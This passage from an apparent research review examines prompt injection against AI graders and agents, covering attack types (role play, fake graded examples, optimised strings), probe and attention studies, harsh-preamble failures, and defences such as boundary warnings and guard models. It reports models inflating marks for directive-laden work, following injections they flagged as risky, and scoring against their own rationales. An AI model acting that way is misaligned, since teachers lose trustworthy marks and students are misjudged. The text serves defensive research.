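| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |

GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model, was the hardest to hijack, which fits the claim about obedience, but it was also the least able to complete its tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were equally good at the users' tasks, but GPT-5.4 followed fewer injected instructions. The reduction was about half according to the AI judge and about a quarter according to the automatic checks.

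The relationship between size and robustness varied across the other families. The larger model was more robust in the Llama and Gemma families but less robust in the Qwen family, although the Qwen comparison mixes two generations. Across 16 models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. This would mean that more capable models were slightly more resistant, but with so few models the correlation could easily be due to chance. The calculation also left out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

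The software around the model mattered too. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own set-up and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. The tools probably don't explain the whole drop, since some attacks would likely have failed on a second attempt in the original set-up as well. Still, a model's vulnerability in one program doesn't reliably predict its vulnerability in another, and none of these agent results can replace a test of grading.

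### Ability, preference or authority

"Training causes the failure" could mean three different things, and they call for different remedies.

Training may give a model the ability to carry out an instruction wherever it appears. A base model would then resist injected instructions because it doesn't know how to act on them. The Qwen2.5-7B pair fits this account, as do the weak agents that failed at both the attacker's task and the user's. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 completed the same share of users' tasks but followed injected instructions at different rates. If ability were the only factor, a school would have to accept an incompetent grader to get a safe one.

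Training may make a model prefer compliance to accuracy, even when it has recognised that the work is bad. Sahoo and colleagues call this "Helpfulness Bias". It may have occurred in the Hong Kong study, where DeepSeek V3 raised a failing answer to a top grade while still criticising it. But nobody has shown that this happens more often after RLHF than before it.

Training may teach a model to follow instructions without teaching it whose instructions count. The model would then obey instructions in a student's work for the same reason that it obeys the teacher's. Nguyen and colleagues report this kind of behaviour in GPT-5, which often treated injected instructions as legitimate steps in the user's task and carried them out along with the rest of it. This looks more like a failure to recognise the attack than a wish to please the attacker.

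Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on authority. They trained Llama-3.3-70B further to answer the user's request and ignore requests inside the data. On SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 ordinary requests with an unrelated request added to each, the share of successful attacks fell from 99.7% to 4.0%. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the instruction-following test above, barely changed, from 44.2% to 44.7%. At least for the kinds of attack tested, a model can therefore learn to ignore other people's instructions without getting worse at following its user's.

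The extra training might have helped by teaching the model about authority, or by suppressing a preference for compliance that RLHF had created. Its success therefore doesn't show that a lack of such training caused the original weakness.

The commercial models in the same paper show how uneven this learning can be. Injected instructions succeeded on 52.6% of the SEP samples and 0.2% of the AgentDojo samples with GPT-5, compared with 37.4% and 20.4% with GPT-4o. The newer model was more vulnerable to harmless extra requests but far less vulnerable to hijacking of its tools. A general increase in helpfulness would have raised both rates. A more natural explanation is that OpenAI concentrated its defences on agents, where an attack can do serious damage. However, the SEP figure counts a sample if any of six versions of the attack worked, and commercial services may include filters outside the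 model.

A request for a higher mark resembles the SEP requests more than it resembles an order to send someone's money elsewhere, so defences built for agents may not help graders much.

### Is the grader being sycophantic?

Sahoo and colleagues connect their results to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear rather than the truth. The suspected cause is similar, since RLHF rewards agreement whenever people prefer a response that agrees with them to a correct one. They argue that safety training focuses on harmful output and overlooks "Over-Compliance". They expect the same problem wherever a model judges evidence, including in legal review and medical diagnosis.

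Sycophancy can explain an inflated grade only if the model mistakes the student for its user. A sycophantic model tries to please its user, who in a grading system is the teacher. The teacher wants accurate marks, so pleasing the teacher would mean ignoring the instruction hidden in the student's work. The model may confuse the two when a program sends the submission as the user's message, but its sycophancy toward the student would then be a result of that confusion.

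The pattern of successful attacks doesn't look especially like sycophancy either. Several strategies in the January study appeal to a relationship by complimenting the grader, claiming shared values or suggesting that a harsh mark would be disloyal. A sycophantic model should respond to these, but the study ranked them as less severe than role play and directives that dictate the form of the reply. In the December 2025 study, GPT-4.1 Mini almost never followed the plain demand for full marks but almost always followed the role play, even though the student's wish is equally obvious in both. Role play adds a new description of the grader's job, so the model may be treating that description as its task instead of trying to please the student.

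Researchers could test whether sycophancy or misplaced obedience causes the failure by comparing the marks an AI grader gives to two versions of a failing submission. In one, the student expresses hope for a high mark and mentions how much depends on it, but asks for nothing. In the other, the student orders the grader to give a high mark and expresses no feeling. A higher mark for the first version would suggest sycophancy, and a higher mark for the second would suggest misplaced obedience.

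### An experiment that could settle it

The studies above compare models that differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of helpfulness training, researchers would start with a single base model, train several copies of it differently, and have all of them grade the same work. Five copies would cover the main possibilities:

- **Grading only:** examples of submissions with correct marks, and no general instructions
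- **Instructions:** general instruction tuning, followed by the same grading examples
- **Compliance:** the "instructions" copy, with added RLHF that rewards doing what the prompt asks
- **Accuracy:** the "instructions" copy, with the same amount of RLHF, but rewarding correct answers even when the prompt asks for something else
- **Authority:** the "instructions" copy, with added examples in which the teacher's text and the student's text conflict and the teacher's wins

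The submissions should include both programs that pass their tests and programs that fail them, because otherwise a copy that gives every program a failing grade would look perfectly robust. Each copy would grade every submission several times in each of three forms: unchanged, with a harmless comment as a control, and with a directive of the same length as the comment. Comparisons between copies would be fair only if the copies graded the unchanged submissions with about equal accuracy.

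Two more checks would help tell the explanations apart. Researchers could test the copy's ability by moving the directive into the teacher's part of the prompt and seeing whether the copy can carry it out. They could test what the copy recognises by asking it, in a separate request, whether the program works and who wrote the sentence about marks.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
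| Ability | The "grading only" copy resists the directive but can't carry it out for the teacher either. The "instructions" copy does both, and further RLHF changes little. |
| Preference | The "compliance" copy obeys the student much more often than the "accuracy" copy. It does so even on programs that it correctly describes as broken. |
| Authority | The "instructions" copy obeys the student about as often as the teacher. The "authority" copy obeys only the teacher and follows the rubric as well as before. |

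More than one explanation could be right. A model might need general instruction tuning before it can act on a directive, and RLHF might then make it do so more often. Measuring how much each stage adds to the failure would show where a developer should intervene. Researchers would also need to repeat the training from different random starting points and with a second base model, since a difference seen in a single run could be due to chance.

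A university could do part of this. Chen and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter model its extra training in under half an hour on eight H100 processors, and their 70-billion-parameter model took seven hours on eight of the newer H200s. Those times cover only the last stage of training. They could not afford to put models of several sizes through one complete training recipe, which they describe as the ideal way to study how vulnerability changes with capability.

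## What happens inside the model when a directive wins?

At least four failures could lead a grader to give 100 to the function that returns nothing, and we can't tell from the mark alone which one occurred.

| What goes wrong | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't register the directive as an instruction, and the words sway the mark like any other text. | Neither its internal state nor its answer to a direct question separates attacked submissions from clean ones. |
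| It registers the directive but takes it for the teacher's. | When asked who wrote the sentence, it names the teacher. |
| It knows that the student wrote the directive and obeys anyway. | It names the student and still gives the directive as a reason for the mark. |
| It judges the work correctly, then writes a different score. | Its reasoning calls the work wrong, but the mark is a pass. |

These failures can occur together. A model may follow an instruction even though it internally represents the instruction as the student's and the code as broken. Most of the evidence comes from tool-using agents, and only two of the studies below looked inside a model while it graded.

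### Noticing a directive without resisting it

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the prompt from these numbers.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, using only the hidden state from just before the model began its reply. On unfamiliar attacks and tasks, the probes had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random injected case above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

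The models often obeyed injections that a probe had detected. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and next action in 634 turns where the probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of turns, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but didn't defend against it. In 30.9% it never mentioned the risk, and in 22.1% it recognised the risk and acted safely.

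Those shares come from Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, in especially hard settings. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, carried out only 0.4% of the injected tasks across the full benchmark. Still, the Qwen3-8B results show that a model can write that an instruction is suspect and then follow it.

### Readable early, effective late

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so to learn whether a signal matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Yu, Xing and colleagues did this in *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026), mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, an older model with 28 layers.

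The researchers began by tracing where the model separates instructions from data. The same command appeared in some prompts as a request to carry out and in others as part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. A probe distinguished the two uses with an AUROC of 0.92, even after the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51. In an easier test with tool outputs, the probe was right every time from layer 4 onwards.

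Next they tested at which layers changing the hidden state changes the model's choice. They used 100 pairs of ordinary requests, with one request in each pair needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. While the model processed one request, they overwrote the hidden state of the last token before its reply with the state from the other request. The model never switched tools at layer 16 and below, but always did at layer 18. They then copied only the component that distinguishes instructions from data. This changed no choices up to layer 16, 82% at layer 18 and 98% at layer 22. Copying everything except that component changed at most 7%.

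The model's state distinguishes an instruction from data many layers before editing that distinction affects what the model does. But both requests in each pair were genuine user instructions that differed only in the tool they needed, so the experiment shows that the choice is sensitive to this component, not that the model mistook data for an instruction. Yu and colleagues also caution that such edits don't establish how an unedited model decides.

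They tested real attacks separately, on runs of the agent benchmark AgentDojo. To get a "hijack" component, they took the average difference in hidden states between runs where the model obeyed an injection and runs where it resisted. They then weakened that component at layer 20.

| Edit to Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack component, last token before the action | 84.4% | 31.3% |
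| Hijack component, injected text | 84.4% | 28.1% |
| Hijack component, a random token | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Hijack component, larger set of Slack tasks | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| Instruction-versus-data component, same Slack tasks | 34.6% | 33.8% |

The component that had controlled the choice of tool did almost nothing against the Slack attacks. The component that worked was found by comparing runs with different outcomes. It may combine a mistake about where the text came from, a readiness to comply and anything else that differed between the runs, so we can't use it to tell which failure occurred. It also didn't transfer well to other sources of text, and on Llama-3.1-8B a fixed edit didn't reduce the success of attacks that adapted to it.

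The layer of the edit also mattered. In runs with three or more steps, attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time after a single edit at layer 20 but 84.1% after one at layer 24. Across runs of all lengths, editing the whole tool output at layer 24 removed most of this difference, which suggests that after the single edit the model was still drawing on the injected text elsewhere in the prompt.

Yu and colleagues also compared six models on a simpler set of attacks, without any edits.

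| Model | Ordinary tasks completed correctly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (compressed) | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% |

Success rates tended to rise with size among the Qwen models, though not steadily. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of all, about 20 points below a Qwen model of nearly the same size, so training or prompt format probably matters at least as much as size.

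### Where the attention goes

Attention is how a model draws information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a fixed total weight among those tokens. Li and colleagues at Michigan State measured these weights in Qwen3-4B and averaged them over all layers and heads. Their handwritten directives raised the marks this model gave in 60% of cases.

On an ordinary answer, each rubric sentence received an attention weight of about 0.005 to 0.015. When the answer contained a directive, attention to the rubric fell by about 0.001, compared with 0.0002 elsewhere, and the directive received more attention than the rubric. After the researchers added a warning to the prompt, the warning received the most attention, and the rubric again received more than the directive. The directive still received about as much attention as other parts of the student's answer.

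These averages are consistent with a directive distracting the grader, but they don't prove that the shift in attention raised the mark. The total attention weight is fixed, so any added sentence takes some from the rest, and the comparison had no harmless sentence as a control. A model may also need to attend to a directive to reject it. Averaging over every head can also hide a few that determine the outcome.

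The three warnings that Li and colleagues compared illustrate the problem.

| Warning | Attention to the warning | Fall in attention to the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, telling the grader to treat it as data | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| After the answer, asking for a check for manipulation | 0.071 | About 28% |
| After the answer, restricting the final grade | About 0.090 | About 32% |

The warning that received the most attention reduced attention to the directive much less than the warning placed before the answer did. Li and colleagues suggest that an early warning shapes how the model first interprets the directive, while a late one has to correct an existing interpretation. This comparison measures only attention, so it doesn't show how the warnings affected marks.

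Selected attention heads can be more informative than an average across heads. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals on 2,000 attacks against each of two recent open models. One signal tracks how far the attention of certain heads shifts away from the user's instruction. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its AUROC for separating attacks from harmless prompts was 0.949 when the attacks succeeded but only 0.691 when they failed. A probe trained to detect the presence of an injection did better on failed attacks (0.898) than on successful ones (0.637). The pattern was the same on Gemma-4-26B.

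Registering an attack less clearly may make the model more likely to follow it, or blatant attacks may simply be easier both to detect and to refuse. Gupta and Tembey measured associations and didn't edit the heads, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

### Mistaking who is speaking

An early clue that graders confuse their sources came from essay grading. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) trained a probe to predict the marks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would give. The probe's predictions at the end of the student's essay already correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 with the final marks, before the model had written any of the analysis it was supposed to base the mark on.

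The researchers then searched automatically for strings of tokens that pushed the hidden state towards the one associated with top marks. The three best strings all contained the word "user" near the start. They tested these strings on Gemini 1.5 Flash, removing words one at a time, and found that removing "user" greatly reduced the gain in marks.

During tuning, Llama learns to recognise a user's turn by a role tag that contains the word "user". Yamamura and Ganguli suggest that this word in a string made the grader treat the rest of the string as its user's opinion. The strings lost most of their effect on a model retrained with a different tag, which supports this explanation. Replacing the positive words with their opposites lowered marks, so the grader seemed to follow the stated opinion whether it was positive or negative.

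The strings sometimes lowered the marks of weak essays, so they are poor evidence of false certification. The word was essential for those strings to work on those 2024 models, but ordinary directives can work without it.

In 2026, Ye and colleagues found a broader form of the same confusion. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained probes to recognise the tags' effect on the hidden state. When they then labelled real user messages as tool output, the way the text sounded outweighed the label. In four open models, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

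This confusion also predicted whether a model would obey. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model internally represented the command as least like user text, and 70% when it represented it as most like user text. The surrounding text could have affected obedience in other ways, but holding the command constant makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated attacks.

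The instruction-versus-data edit that failed on Slack tasks doesn't refute this account, because a component learned from short, simple prompts may not capture the same confusion during a long run.

Li and colleagues noticed that AI graders often referred to "your updated instruction" when explaining a raised mark, as if the teacher had written the directive. But one of their directives includes the claim that the teacher wrote it, so the grader may only have been repeating that claim.

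### Where reasoning models break the hierarchy

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives researchers another way to locate a failure. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave three such models a system instruction and a later user message that conflicted with it, separated by zero, four or eight harmless exchanges. When a model broke the hierarchy, an AI judge used its reasoning to find the earliest step that had gone wrong:

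- **Identification:** the reasoning leaves out or misstates an instruction that the model should follow.
- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but mistakes their source or ranks them wrongly.
- **Response:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the answer violates it.

The most common failure depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at conflict resolution when the instructions were close together, but increasingly at identification as the distance between them grew. On attempts to extract protected text, Qwen mostly failed at conflict resolution, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the response stage. In one example, the reasoning included a statement that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the answer contained the code.

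When identification fails here, the model usually fails to identify the higher-ranking instruction. In grading, the model would detect the student's directive but not the rubric.

Kariyappa and Suh also tested Gemma-4-31B-IT with a system prompt that required English and a user who asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet it could still recognise the violation when asked about it separately. It was almost always right about whether the request conflicted with the system prompt and whether the reply had broken it.

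Written reasoning is useful evidence but not a complete record of what the model computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge. Similarly, a grader's score and comments can diverge even without an attacker. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, an instructor's edit left a grader with conflicting instructions, and its score stopped following the rubric while its written comments still did.

### Does the grader see the bug?

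Sahoo and colleagues say that their graders stop reading the code and obey the directive, but elsewhere in the paper they call the failure "purely a result of model hallucination". These are different claims, because a grader can obey the directive without wrongly judging that the code works. Marks alone can't show whether a model detected the bug and passed the code anyway.

Asking separately whether the code works, as in the training experiment proposed earlier, would be a simple test. For every failing program that passed because of a directive, researchers would open a new conversation with the same model, leave out the rubric and ask for no mark. For the vowel counter, they could ask what the function returns for the word "apple". They would ask once with the directive still in the code and once without it. There are three informative results:

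- If the model thinks the code works even without the directive, it can't see the bug, and the directive merely pushed up the mark of work it had already misjudged.
- If it finds the bug only after the researchers remove the directive, the directive interferes with its judgement of the code.
- If it finds the bug both times, it can recognise the failure even with the directive present, and the mark doesn't reflect what it is able to see.

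The last result would support the claim but not prove it. Gemma's answers about English and French show that a model can answer a focused question correctly without using that information in its main task. Similarly, a grader that has to return five numbers may never check what the function does with "apple".

With an open model, researchers could train a probe on clean gradings to tell working programs from broken ones, then read it while the model grades programs containing hidden directives. If the probe still indicates broken code when the model gives full marks, the information was available inside the model and the mark contradicted it. If the signal disappears, it would be more accurate to say that the grader had stopped reading the code.

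## Can a teacher's own instruction also override the evidence?

A teacher's own instruction can also override the evidence, at least with many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September 2026, Habibullah and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia published *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, a study that involved no attack on the grader. When they added a short instruction to be strict, like one a teacher might write, 14 of 17 open-weight models stopped giving usable marks. Three of them gave almost every student zero.

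### An instruction written in good faith

Teachers may ask for strictness because models can mark too leniently. AI4RA's *LLM as a judge the importance of harshness*, a page on a University of Idaho website, describes a developer who found an AI judge's verdicts too "nice" to reveal subtle flaws and added three lines telling it to be harsh.

Habibullah and colleagues ran their main experiment on a practical exam in computer vision, the programming of software that interprets images. The exam had 570 students, and two people independently marked each student's work. Three questions counted towards a total of 35 marks.

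The AI grader received one question at a time, with the rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines, a breakdown of the marks for each part, and the student's code. It returned a score and a written rationale. It didn't run the code, and the researchers had removed any output the code had produced, so it had to judge whether a program worked by reading it.

The team tested 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings. The default prompt described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict preamble replaced that description with three sentences:

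- The first called the grader a "HARSH teaching assistant".
- The second told it to give the lowest score it could defend to any task that was incomplete, buggy or different from what the rubric asked for.
- The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

### How far the marks were from human marks

The study's main measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's total and the average of the two human totals:

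mean absolute error = (sum of |model's total − average human total|) / number of students

Suppose the human averages for three students are 20, 25 and 30, and the model gives 18, 26 and 33. The distances are 2, 1 and 3, so the average error is 2 marks. This doesn't show whether the model marks too high or too low, so the researchers also report the bias, which averages the differences with their plus and minus signs. Here the bias is about +0.7, so the model's marks are slightly higher than the human ones on average.

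The benchmark was the average gap between the two human totals for the same student, which was 2.61 marks out of 35. The comparison slightly favours the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. The average gap also varied widely between pairs of graders, from 0.85 to 3.55 marks.

The researchers treated an error of 8 marks or more, about three times the benchmark, as outside the usable range. With the default prompt, all 17 open-weight models stayed below that threshold. The table shows seven of these models and four closed models, which run only on their developers' services.

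| Model | Type | Error, default prompt | Error, strict preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | Open-weight | 2.85 | 9.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open-weight | 3.14 | 9.82 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Open-weight | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Open-weight | 3.66 | 26.03 |
| GLM-4-9B | Open-weight | 4.31 | 25.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Open-weight | 4.50 | 14.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight | 7.31 | 26.04 |
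| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 4.69 | 6.90 |

The human totals averaged about 26, so a model that gives everyone zero has an error of about 26. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave everyone zero, and GLM-4-9B came close, with an average mark of 0.56. The closed models became harsher but kept grading. GPT-5.5, for instance, went from slightly better than the human benchmark to clearly worse.

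Model size didn't predict how much damage the strict preamble did. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an error of 21.02. The two largest open-weight models stayed in the usable range, but both belong to the Qwen family, which could explain their resistance instead of size. The third model to stay in range, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, barely did, with an error of 7.92.

Part of the increase in error could be legitimate obedience. The human graders worked without the harsh instruction, so a model that followed it should give lower marks than they did. But the preamble contained no instruction to give working programs zero, so legitimate obedience can't explain a model that gives zero to all 570 students.

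### The sentences that did the damage

To find the cause, the researchers tested the sentences separately on three models. The table shows the error for each combination.

| Model | Default prompt | "Harsh" role only | Role and lowest defensible score | Role and no partial credit | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
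| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The harsh role alone added less than 2 marks of error. Adding either sentence about withholding credit increased the error much more, and the ban on partial credit alone made Mistral and Llama stop grading. When the researchers kept both of those sentences but called the grader "fair", Mistral's error was still 25.05. When they changed only "strict" to "harsh" in the default prompt, its error was only 4.23.

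The tone still had some effect. With both credit sentences in place, "harsh" produced a larger error than "strict", "rigorous" or "fair" in all five models tested this way. GLM-4-32B's error was outside the usable range only with "harsh", at 9.66, compared with 6.41 to 7.43 for the other three words.

### Zero in the score, credit in the comments

The ban on partial credit contradicts the rubric, which gives marks for separate parts of each question. Some graders seemed to follow both. With the strict preamble, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on the first question, but in 86 of those cases (20%) it awarded marks for some parts in its written rationale. Qwen3-Coder-30B did the same in 152 of 357 cases (43%).

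In the clearest example, both human graders gave a student 12 out of 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed parts worth 10 marks and wrote that the student had completed most tasks correctly. It also wrote that the student had set up one part of the network incorrectly and skipped a bonus task, and then it entered a score of zero.

One explanation is that the score followed the ban while the rationale followed the rubric. But this fits only some of the failures. The researchers sorted 19 runs with the strict preamble, from the 17 open-weight models and two Gemini models, by where the zeros fell:

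- In five runs, the model mostly gave zero for whole submissions.
- In five, it often gave zero on one question but awarded marks on another.
- In nine, it rarely gave zero on the first question but marked students down more generally.

You can't tell from the size of the error which of these happened. Gemma-3-27B had a larger error than GLM-4-32B, even though GLM-4-32B gave 273 students a zero on the first question and Gemma-3-27B gave none.

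The explanation also failed a direct test. If the conflict caused the zeros, removing the breakdown of marks should have reduced the error by weakening the case for partial credit. Instead, the error rose in all five models tested, by between 0.15 and 6.42 marks. The breakdown may have protected the score by giving the model subtotals above zero. But the rubric stayed in the prompt, so the test reduced the conflict without removing it. Habibullah and colleagues therefore say they have classified the mechanism but have not explained it.

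Scores and comments can also disagree when the prompt has no harsh preamble. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes AI judges that named the key error in a student's mathematics but still gave too many marks. So a mismatch between score and comments is weak evidence of conflicting instructions.

### The same preamble on a second exam

Habibullah and colleagues repeated the experiment on a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, marked out of about 65. Two totals given by human graders to the same student differed by 5.13 marks on average, so the researchers raised the limit of the usable range in proportion, to 15.7.

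This time the preamble increased the error of ten open-weight models and reduced it for seven. With the default prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too generously, and the added harshness offset some of that generosity. With the preamble, Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 10.44 marks too generous on average to 1.55 marks too harsh, and its error fell from 11.12 to 5.58. On the vision exam, the preamble had more than tripled its error.

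Four open-weight models fell outside the usable range, including Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave everyone zero. The closed models' errors changed little, going from 3.54 to 3.70 for GPT-5.5, from 3.40 to 3.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 4.30 to 5.11 for GPT-5.4. The team didn't test Claude Opus 5 with the strict preamble on this exam.

A preamble that happens to offset a model's generous marking may stop working when the model changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models' average marks for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, and moving to a newer version of a model shifted its average by up to 133. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), also found no single prompt that suited every case. They tested 27 prompts on each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 153 psychology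 essays from three British universities. The best combination of model and prompt differed between universities, and the worst combination at each university was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark.

A teacher's instruction can also raise marks far too much. When Habibullah and colleagues added a preamble asking for leniency, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of about 57 marks on the machine-learning exam, compared with about 30 from the human graders. Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheaper closed model, was 17.8 marks too generous on average, which took it out of the usable range. Like false certification, this inflation could pass work that deserves to fail, but it differs because the students' work contained no directive.

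### Changing the prompt or training the model

The simplest fix is to delete the sentences about withholding credit. The researchers also tested two fixes that keep the strict preamble, using four models and 100 students from the vision exam. Grading each part of the rubric in a separate request brought only GLM-4-32B back into the usable range. In the other, the model graded each answer once with the strict prompt and once with the default prompt, then settled the differences in a third request. This brought errors back to roughly their default level, but took three times as many requests as using the default prompt alone.

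Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a task, worked much better. The researchers trained five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 answers from the two exams. The target for each answer was the average of the two human marks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

They then tested the models on students whose work was not in the training set. The average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the vision exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine-learning exam. Both errors were lower than the human benchmarks for the same students, which were 2.83 and 5.19.

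After fine-tuning, the strict preamble and two milder versions raised the error by at most 0.32 marks. Before fine-tuning, the strict preamble had raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After it, the error was 1.89 without the preamble and 1.85 with it. The lenient preamble still raised the error, by up to 1.81 marks with Qwen3-Coder-30B.

These tests used the same two exams as the training, so they don't show whether the resistance would carry over to a third exam. Because the fine-tuned models largely ignore the preamble, a teacher who really wanted to ban partial credit might be unable to do so with that sentence.

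### When both instructions come from the teacher

An instruction hierarchy wouldn't help here, because the preamble and the rubric both come from the teacher. A grader that perfectly separated the teacher's text from the student's would still have to choose between the preamble and the rubric. Better separation could therefore keep a grader from following a student's directive, but it wouldn't prevent every case of a grader following instructions too readily.

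Habibullah and colleagues didn't show that the two failures have the same cause. Llama-3.1-8B is prone to both, and handwritten directives raised every mark it gave in the Michigan State study, but the experiments used different prompts and tasks. They also didn't compare models with and without helpfulness training, so they can't tell whether that training is responsible.

Models often settle such conflicts without reporting them. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles of equal rank, such as a buyer and a seller. When the models were asked whether the roles were compatible, 96% of replies mentioned the conflict. When they were given an ordinary task, half the replies never mentioned it, and 45% followed one role and dropped the other. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet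 detected contradictory requests well when asked to look for them, but alerted the user only 45% of the time. GPT-4o answered without alerting the user in 97.5% of cases with one or two contradictions. A grader that is allowed to return only numbers cannot report a conflict even if it detects one.

AI judges don't always follow the teacher's material either. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference answers that AI judges were supposed to use. When a new answer contradicted what a judge had learned in training, the judge tended to rely on its training instead.

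## How much do warnings and injection detectors help?

A school usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can add a warning to the prompt, mark off the submission as data, screen the work or the grading output with a separate guard model, or have several models grade the same work. In the June 2026 study by Li and colleagues at Michigan State, a guard model on the input stopped far more attacks than warnings did. However, guard models also flag some honest work, and how much depends heavily on the kind of text.

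### Warnings and boundaries in the prompt

The Michigan team tested the three warnings described earlier, separately and combined. The boundary warning puts the student's answer between two markers and tells the grader to ignore any instructions, rubrics or roles inside them. It had reduced Qwen3-4B's attention to the directive the most. The warning after the answer lists common tricks, such as invented scores and appeals to authority, and the one after the rubric repeats which rubric is valid.

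These warnings changed the grades of unattacked answers by less than 1% on average, so they do little harm to honest students. The table shows the share of attacked answers whose grade rose by any amount, both with these warnings and with PIGuard, the best guard model in the study.

| Grader | Handwritten directives: no defence | Warning | PIGuard | Fake graded examples: no defence | Warning | PIGuard |
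|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 81% | 73% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 65% | 73% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 85% | 84% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 47% | 40% | 16% |
| Mean | 66% | 46% | 8% | 68% | 65% | 18% |

Warnings helped against handwritten directives, especially with Qwen3-4B, but did little against fake examples. With GPT-5 Mini, fake examples succeeded slightly more often after the warning, and the success rate of directives refined by a second model rose from 28% to 41%. Averaged over all three kinds of attack, the success rate stayed between 44% and 63% for every grader except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it was 16%.

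The choice of grader mattered more than the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a warning resisted handwritten directives far better than Llama-3.1-8B with one. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) also reports large differences between models in about 40,000 gradings of student and research papers. Simple directives had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but they raised the scores GPT-4o mini gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The scores Gemini 3 Pro gave rose by more than 10 points in some tests with long papers.

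A boundary around the student's text works only if the student can't fake its end marker. The grader built by Hajizada and colleagues therefore replaces any copies of its markers in the text, removes invisible control characters and flags suspicious ones for review. They didn't test their attacks without these defences, so GPT-4.1's resistance may have come from the model itself.

Their software also keeps each score within its allowed range, which prevents a mark of 50 out of 10, but not an undeserved 10.

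### A guard model on the input

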